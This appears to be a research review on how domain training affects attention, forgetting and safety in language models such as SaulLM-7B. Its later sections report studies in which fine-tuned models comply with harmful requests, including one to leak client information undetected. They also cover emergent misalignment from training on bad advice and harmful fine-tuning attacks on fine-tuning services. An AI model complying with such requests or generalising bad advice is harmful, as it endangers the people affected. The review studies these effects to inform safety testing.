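Han and colleagues froze attention separately during instruction fine-tuning on English data (Alpaca) and Korean data (KoAlpaca), using 12.6 million tokens per run. The table shows how much freezing reduced forgetting, with the change in learning in brackets.

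| Data and frozen part | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, attention | 42.7% (−0.7%) | 30.2% (+0.4%) | 15.5% (+0.1%) |
| Korean, feed-forward | 8.2% (−23.1%) | 47.8% (−16.3%) | 26.1% (−26.3%) |
| English, attention | 16.0% (−1.0%) | 7.0% (−0.5%) | 17.2% (−1.5%) |
| English, feed-forward | 27.9% (−5.8%) | 39.7% (−3.7%) | 44.8% (−15.4%) |

The best evidence that changes to attention parameters contribute to forgetting comes from freezing those parameters during training. In all six cases, the model still learned almost as much, whereas freezing the feed-forward layers always reduced learning more. However, the amount of forgetting that freezing attention prevented varied widely, from 7% to 43%.

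Han and colleagues leave open whether attention contributes independently to the loss. Freezing attention changes the vectors that reach the output embeddings, so some of the benefit may come from those embeddings changing less. The shares attributed to different parts therefore overlap and can add up to more than 100%. The study also has no control that freezes an equal number of other parameters. But the number of frozen parameters alone can't explain the Korean result in Pythia-410M, because freezing the feed-forward layers, which have twice as many parameters as the attention layers, removed only 8.2% of the loss.

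The experiment is also weak evidence about attention weights, because it froze the value and output matrices along with the query and key matrices, and attention could still shift as lower layers changed. Freezing only the query and key matrices in one run, and only the value and output matrices in another, would help show which of them cause the loss of general ability.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested the opposite approach, training only the attention matrices during narrow fine-tuning on new facts. This reduced forgetting, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. The paper attributes the reduced forgetting to that failure to learn, since training only some of the feed-forward matrices fits the same pattern. Both studies suggest that new knowledge depends mainly on the feed-forward layers, but they don't show how much changes in attention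 harm general ability when the whole model is trained.

English legal text is more like the training data in the table's English rows than in its Korean rows, which would suggest that attention changes play a modest role in the loss of general ability. But those results come from training on a few million tokens of instructions, so they are weak evidence about training on 30 billion tokens of statutes and court opinions.

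### The claim that early heads become more diffuse

Lundstrom-Imanov (2026) claims in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* that, during fine-tuning, heads in early layers spread their attention weights more widely and lose their focus on what earlier tasks required.

The paper has two very different versions. The first, from January 2026, covers six models fine-tuned on sequences of tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering. It reports that 15% to 23% of heads were severely disrupted, that attention entropy rose by 1.8 to 2.4 bits, and that freezing attention reduced forgetting by 64%. The later version covers twenty models fine-tuned on coding, then mathematics, then medical questions. It repeats the claim about early heads but finds that the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network are the most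 vulnerable. Neither version tests continued pretraining.

There are reasons to be cautious about the data in both versions. The first says that Lundstrom-Imanov recorded gradient and representation statistics from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their developers' fine-tuning services. The later version says that the internals of closed models are inaccessible, and therefore limits its internal measurements to ten open models with 27 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In all ten, the final feed-forward matrix changed about 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as the query matrix, a surprisingly narrow range for such different designs.

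Han and colleagues cite this work among studies that disagree about where forgetting occurs, and they blame the disagreement mainly on correlational measures such as how far parameters moved. Their objection applies to the rise in entropy, which could accompany forgetting without causing it, but not to the freezing experiment, which is an intervention. The 64% still needs to be compared with any loss of learning, because preventing a model from learning also prevents forgetting.

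A rise in entropy may also reflect only a weaker attention sink. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 99 others. If the first token's share drops to 65%, entropy rises by 2.1 bits, within the range that Lundstrom-Imanov reports, even though the remaining attention is still spread evenly over the other tokens.

### How training can weaken an attention sink

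Choi and colleagues offer a more specific account, based on vision-language models, which developers make by training a language model on images and text. They found that these models often get worse at following exact instructions, such as length limits or required phrases, and that the decline was greater where the related text-only model had a weaker attention sink.

Each text-only model's attention sink was measured by its median attention weight in roughly the last ten layers. Two vision-language models whose text-only counterpart had a sink of about 91% were 1.8 and 5.4 points less accurate than that counterpart on an instruction-following test. The drop was 7.9 to 9.6 points for three models whose counterparts had sinks of 77% to 81%, and 18.7 points for one whose counterpart had a sink of 56%.

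Their explanation starts with the vector at the sink position, which often has a few enormous components. A head multiplies this vector by its key matrix, so a small change to that matrix can shift the sink's score much more than an ordinary token's. Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the sink's score can move relative to other tokens' scores. If a model doesn't normalise its queries and keys, the limit grows with the size of the parameter change and the lengths of the vectors involved. Some newer models, but not Mistral 7B, rescale each head's queries and keys to a standard size, which removes the vector lengths from the limit.

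Whether the sink survives depends on its initial lead. If the sink has attention weight $a$, its lead is $G=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. If training changes the gap between its score and any other token's by at most $B$, the attention that goes elsewhere afterwards is at most

$$1-a' \le \frac{1}{1+e^{\,G-B}}$$

With the median values for Qwen3-VL ($G=2.36$ and $B=2.06$), a head's sink would keep at least 57% of its attention. With the median values for Qwen2.5-VL ($G=1.18$ and $B=5.01$), the guaranteed minimum is only 2%.

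Whether weaker sinks cause the loss of ability is less certain. When Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on images, most of the loss in instruction following came in the first 1,000 steps, before the sink weakened. The ability then partly recovered while the sink kept weakening. The matched text-only run also lost about five points, although its sink stayed strong. Something other than sink damage must therefore have caused at least the early loss.

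An intervention gives the account some support. Choi and colleagues evened out the largest scale factors in three sets of normalisation parameters in Qwen3-VL, which disabled the amplification that produces the sink. Changing all three sets together lowered instruction-following accuracy by 44 points, while the losses from changing each set alone added up to only 20 points. The sets therefore seem to compensate for one another, but evening out their scale factors may also disrupt other functions.

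Choi and colleagues' text-only run suggests that legal text would damage attention sinks less than images do, even in a model without the protective normalisation, though they did not test continued pretraining. Measuring the sink takes about eight seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, so comparing Mistral 7B with SaulLM-7B-Base would be easy. If SaulLM's sink were weaker, it would be better to check for damage to exact formatting than to factual knowledge, which the vision-language models mostly kept.

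### Attention drift in an image model

Work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives another reason not to treat attention drift as a measure of forgetting. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to classify satellite images or pet breeds, then measured how much of its original accuracy the model kept on CIFAR-100, an unrelated set of everyday images.

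Within a single combination of dataset and training method, the change in attention entropy closely tracked the loss of general ability, with an average absolute rank correlation of 0.86. But the sign varied between combinations, and over all 48 runs the correlation fell to 0.36. A comparison of the model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning tracked the loss much more closely, with a correlation of 0.96. This comparison was almost as informative when made after the first of six passes through the data.

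On the satellite images, full fine-tuning and LoRA raised attention entropy by nearly the same amount, 0.99% and 0.98%. But the fully fine-tuned model kept 41% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the LoRA model kept 86%.

Xia suggests that the direction of the attention change depends on the task. Broader attention helps with satellite images because their textures fill the frame, whereas a pet occupies only part of a picture. Results on two other datasets, one of textures and one of traffic signs, mostly fit this prediction. Broader attention may therefore reflect adaptation rather than damage.

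Attention changes still had some value as a warning. The size of the entropy change, regardless of direction, correlated with retained accuracy at −0.84 over all 48 runs, about as strongly as the size of the parameter change did. All these results are correlational and come from one family of image models. For a legal model, they suggest comparing internal vectors as well as attention weights on general text.

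### Remedies and their measured effects

Replay, which mixes general text into the new training data, is the most established remedy for forgetting in continued pretraining. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on 100 billion tokens each of English, French and German, one language after another. A 560-million-parameter model ended with a loss of about 3.3 over all three languages without replay and about 3.0 when half of each batch was text from earlier training. With 25% replay, the loss was between the two.

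Replay takes more compute because the model processes the old text as well as the new. With 25% replay, training takes 1.33 times as much compute as training without replay, and with 50% it takes twice as much. The study found that 25% replay was a better use of compute than a larger model, but 50% replay was not.

The benefit of mixing in general data varies. For mathematics training, *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) reports that mixed data gave general scores 12% higher on average than mathematics data alone, and mathematics scores 0.6% lower. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect in Qwen3-1.7B, where replay recovered about a quarter of the MMLU points lost in mathematics training and a third of those lost in medical training.

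Replay can even help with the new domain. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), replay made training data about 1.5 times as effective for mathematics but only 1.09 times as effective for code.

None of these studies shows whether replay works by preserving attention. *Replay on Demand* (2026) uses models with continued pretraining on legal text at 0% and about 10%, 20% and 50% replay. Measuring attention in a set of models like this would show whether the models that forget less also have smaller changes in attention.

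**Slowing the output-embedding updates** requires no old text. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone, which cuts the update for a typical rare token to less than a thousandth of its full size. In seven combinations of model and Korean text, this removed 39% to 68% of forgetting without reducing learning. Results were less consistent for Pythia-410M, where forgetting fell by an average of 33% over six random seeds and learning fell by 7%.

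The method also works well with a little replay, as separate Korean runs showed:

| Forgetting removed | Qwen2.5-0.5B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% replay | 27.7% | 38.4% |
| Slower output-embedding updates | 69.5% | 42.9% |
| Both | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The gains also appeared on benchmarks. Training Pythia-6.9B on mathematics with 1% replay lowered its average accuracy on five general tests from 65.9% to 62.7%. With a milder version of the slowdown, accuracy fell only to 65.4%.

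The slowdown has to happen during training. When Han and colleagues tried to undo the shared drift of the absent tokens afterwards, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, apparently because the model had already adjusted to the drift. The method helps less when few tokens are absent, and it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting in instruction fine-tuning on English data. The longest runs used 400 million tokens, about 1/75 of the number used in SaulLM-7B's continued pretraining.

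Freezing attention reduced forgetting by 7% to 43% in the instruction fine-tuning runs, with almost no loss of learning. It may limit learning more in continued pretraining. Tran and colleagues found that attention changes mattered a great deal for learning a new language. In the work by Tokui and colleagues, some models could still improve on long texts with attention frozen, but others could not. A developer of a legal model should therefore try freezing attention on a short run first and check the loss on both legal and general text.

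## Whether domain training causes unwanted behaviour through attention

A model can keep its general knowledge after domain training and still become worse at refusing harmful requests or telling the truth. Fine-tuning chat models on medical, legal, financial or chemical data has weakened their refusals by anywhere from less than one percentage point to dozens. No published study seems to have made this before-and-after comparison for continued pretraining on raw professional text. The evidence that attention heads can contribute to unwanted behaviour comes from narrow fine-tuning on deliberately bad advice, which is very different from training on statutes and court opinions.

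### Domain models compared with general-purpose ones

Continued pretraining usually starts from a base model that hasn't learned to refuse requests, so there is little refusal behaviour to lose. Developers teach refusals later, along with the rest of a chat model's behaviour. If a legal chat model is unsafe, legal text might have made refusals harder to learn, or developers might not have taught it to refuse.

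*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 2,635 harmful requests about law, finance and medicine, with each specialised model tested only on its own field. Three experts had agreed that each request broke a rule of professional conduct. One request was for a way to leak client information to the press without getting caught. Two AI judges scored the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

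Hui and colleagues found that SaulLM-7B-Instruct frequently complied with unethical requests, as did another legal model and a financial one. The legal models often treated such a request as a client's question and suggested a workaround. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused far more reliably, but they had probably received much more safety training. Hui and colleagues didn't test SaulLM's base model, Mistral 7B, so their results can't show what legal training changed.

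*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) offers a clue about the cause. It examined medical and financial versions of Llama 3 8B, made by continued pretraining on domain text with added questions and answers. Both were less safe than Llama 3 8B Instruct, but neither had received safety training. The experiment then added the parameter changes from domain training and from chat training to the same base model:

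$$\hat\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{domain}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The merged models were about as safe as the chat model and lost little of their medical or financial skill. In these two cases, the changes from domain training did not prevent refusals, so the unsafe behaviour is more likely due to missing safety training than to damage. However, merging made a mathematics model built on Qwen2.5 both less safe and worse at mathematics.

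Raw text can affect a model's later behaviour if the text is relevant to that behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), continued pretraining on one billion tokens, half of them about AI systems behaving well or badly, changed how often the models behaved badly. A legal corpus contains little text about how AI systems behave.

### Chat models before and after domain fine-tuning

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used instruction fine-tuning, not continued pretraining, to train small chat models on medical, legal and financial questions and answers. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that two of the models failed to refuse, and their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favours true answers over common misconceptions.

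| Training data | Gemma 2 2B, not refused | Llama 3.2 1B, not refused | Gemma 2 2B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 8.5% | 0.531 | 0.434 |
| Medical | 11.8% | 13.3% | 0.462 | 0.408 |
| Legal | 2.2% | 10.2% | 0.523 | 0.456 |
| Financial | 4.3% | 11.2% | 0.475 | 0.456 |

Legal training had the smallest effect on refusals in both models, and Llama 3.2 1B became slightly more truthful after it. A third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before training.

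Paramkusham trained small additions to the attention matrices and did not change the feed-forward layers, so changes to attention parameters are enough to weaken refusals somewhat. But the additions applied to all four of a head's matrices, so a change in attention weights may not be the cause.

An earlier version of the study reported that legal training had made Llama 3.2 1B comply with 70% of the requests. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed refusals written with a curly one. Correcting this lowered the figure to 10.2%.

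Refusals weakened more in other fine-tuning experiments. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter chat models on 60,000 chemistry teaching examples. The success rate of one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on how each model had been pretrained. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions.

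The subject of the training data may have little effect on whether unwanted behaviour appears. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests in ordinary models, but barely changed it in models whose pretraining had included safety material. Any further training on data without refusals may weaken a model's tendency to refuse, so safety comparisons need a reference run, just as attention comparisons do.

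Some medical models are safer than their base models, and others are less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several with their base models and found no significant overall safety benefit. UltraMedical was safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The result for MedGemma depended on its size.

Replaying safety examples that contain refusals can prevent the loss. In the chemistry experiment, adding 3,000 examples from the models' original chat training kept the success rate at about 2%. When Paramkusham mixed in a general collection of preferred answers, compliance with harmful requests rose by another 9.6 percentage points on average in the two models that had refused most requests. Most of those answers were helpful replies, so they probably taught the models to comply.

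### Heads shared by misaligned models

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to give dangerous medical advice might start giving harmful answers to questions about politics.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. On 168 prompts outside these subjects, 27% to 35% of their answers were misaligned.

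To trace the heads involved, they collected an aligned and a misaligned answer to each of 50 prompts. They averaged each model's internal vectors over each answer and subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. The mean difference gives a direction $v$ associated with misalignment. They then patched one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the original model's vector $h$ at layer 23 turned towards that direction:

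$$\text{restoration} = \cos(h_{\text{patched}}, v) - \cos(h_{\text{original}}, v)$$

Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three models: heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18, counting from zero. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be below one in a thousand. The overlap is less surprising given that the three models started from the same parameters and all three directions came from the same answers, which the medical model had written.

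Haseeb and Tahir also patched in each model's top five heads together. They then ran the reverse test, replacing those heads' outputs in the fine-tuned model with the original model's outputs while the fine-tuned model generated answers.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shift towards the direction | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Restoration, five selected heads | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
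| Restoration, five random heads | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Misaligned answers, unchanged model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Misaligned answers, selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Misaligned answers, random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The restoration scores are tiny on a scale where identical directions score 1, but the full difference between the models was also small, and the selected heads account for about 22%, 48% and 52% of it. The fall in misaligned answers is stronger evidence because it is a change in behaviour, and for each model it was larger than the effect of any of the ten random sets. The answers also remained coherent.

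The evidence comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and one training run per subject. For the medical model, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2.

The experiment also doesn't show that attention weights changed, because it replaced each head's whole output. Swapping only the attention weights in the same five heads would show how much of the effect comes from them.

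The control model may be the most relevant part of the study for legal or medical developers. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned another copy of the model on harmless medical advice, and the judge found no misaligned answers among the 112 in a pilot test. The prompts differed from those in the main test, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that bad advice, rather than medical subject matter, caused the misalignment. A legal corpus contains fraud, threats and false testimony, but usually in documents that describe or condemn them.

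### Attention sinks and harmful fine-tuning

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did measure attention weights. It studied harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer of a fine-tuning service includes harmful examples in the training data. Even after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, a model gave unsafe answers to 15.1% of malicious instructions. This rose to 27.6% when 100 of the 1,000 training examples were harmful.

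For each head, they measured the average attention weight that other tokens gave to the sink. They compared this value, $\alpha_h$, on harmful answers and on refusals:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

A head that gives the attention sink 70% of its attention on harmful answers and 65% on refusals has a sink divergence of +0.05. Under one existing defence, the number of heads with positive divergence rose by only 5%, from 553 to 580, as the harmful share of the training data rose from zero to half. Harmful answers probably also differ from refusals in length and wording, which can affect attention to the sink.

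Their intervention adds a penalty to the training loss $f(w)$ whenever a head's divergence is positive:

$$\min_w\; f(w) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\max(0, d_h)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues report that the method improved defence by 5.90%, 11.25% and 9.55% on three safety benchmarks, with similar accuracy on the customer's task.

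This is evidence that a training method based on attention sinks can protect refusals, but it doesn't establish that sinks cause harmful behaviour. The penalty requires examples of harmful answers and refusals at every training step, and some of the benefit may come from that extra information. Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test by switching off the heads with positive divergence, but they describe the result inconsistently. They write in a heading and a figure caption that this reduced harmful behaviour, but in the main text they write that it increased harmful behaviour.

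Applying the measure to SaulLM-7B-Instruct would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. The study covers models that could already refuse harmful requests and were then trained on harmful examples. After legal training, a change in sink divergence might reflect only the model responding differently to formal prose.

### Traces of the training subject

Narrow fine-tuning can also change how a model processes text unrelated to its training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their original versions. They ran each pair on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' internal vectors at each of the first five tokens.

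When they added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's vectors, its answers became more like its training data. For example, a model trained on false cake-baking tips began to describe a baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent with access to these traces identified the broad training subject in 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had no traces but could send 50 prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models.

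Most of the models had trained on synthetic documents as additional pretraining text, so the objective resembled that of continued pretraining, but the scale was smaller. Each model had about 40,000 documents of 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in total, all about one false story.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by predicting text about cake in every context. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their training documents and, in two of three cases, better at predicting general text.

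Mixing in pretraining data largely removed the trace. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with two web texts per document the steered answers were close to normal. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

I would expect 30 billion tokens of legal text to leave a faint general lean towards legal wording in SaulLM-7B-Base, without readable details of particular laws. The corpus is about 1,500 times larger than the synthetic ones and covers patents, statutes, company filings and parliamentary debates, so its documents don't share a single story. But nearly all of it is formal and legal, and general text made up only about 2% of SaulLM-7B's training mix. Predicting legal language at the start of a document, before the model has much evidence about the subject, would therefore have lowered its training loss.

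The closest test fits this expectation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that training on varied biomedical, food or satellite images left only a weak trace in three vision-language models, and that general chat training left almost none. The vision-language models learned from instructions about images, so the result is only indirect evidence about continued pretraining. Running the same analysis on Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B-Base would settle the question with fairly little compute.

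A faint trace wouldn't show that a model is safe. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data of models with emergent misalignment weakened the trace, but the misalignment persisted.

### Checks before deployment

A developer who plans to deploy a model after continued pretraining should run these checks:

1. Give the base model and the adapted model the same instruction fine-tuning, including refusals, and compare the two chat models. Otherwise, missing safety training can look like damage from the domain corpus.
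2. Test both models on general harmful requests and on professional ones, such as those from Hui and colleagues. Include harmless requests that sound risky, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts.
3. Have a separate AI model grade the refusals and read a sample by hand. Matching set phrases undercounts refusals after fine-tuning, even when the apostrophes are right.
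4. Test honesty separately, with general questions and with questions about invented cases or statutes. In Paramkusham's results, truthfulness and refusals sometimes moved in opposite directions.
5. Ask open-ended questions unrelated to the domain, and look for harmful advice or a drift into legal language.
6. Repeat the tests after any retraining, even with the same recipe. In one of Paramkusham's settings, three runs that differed only in their random seed failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests.

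Attention measurements can't replace these behavioural tests, except to check whether the attention sink survived training. Even if the sink is intact, the other tests are still needed. No published work seems to show that a particular attention pattern reliably predicts unsafe answers, and a model's answers can change while its attention weights stay the same. Attention measurements are more useful after a test has failed, when comparing the heads' weights on the failed prompts can suggest which heads to patch.
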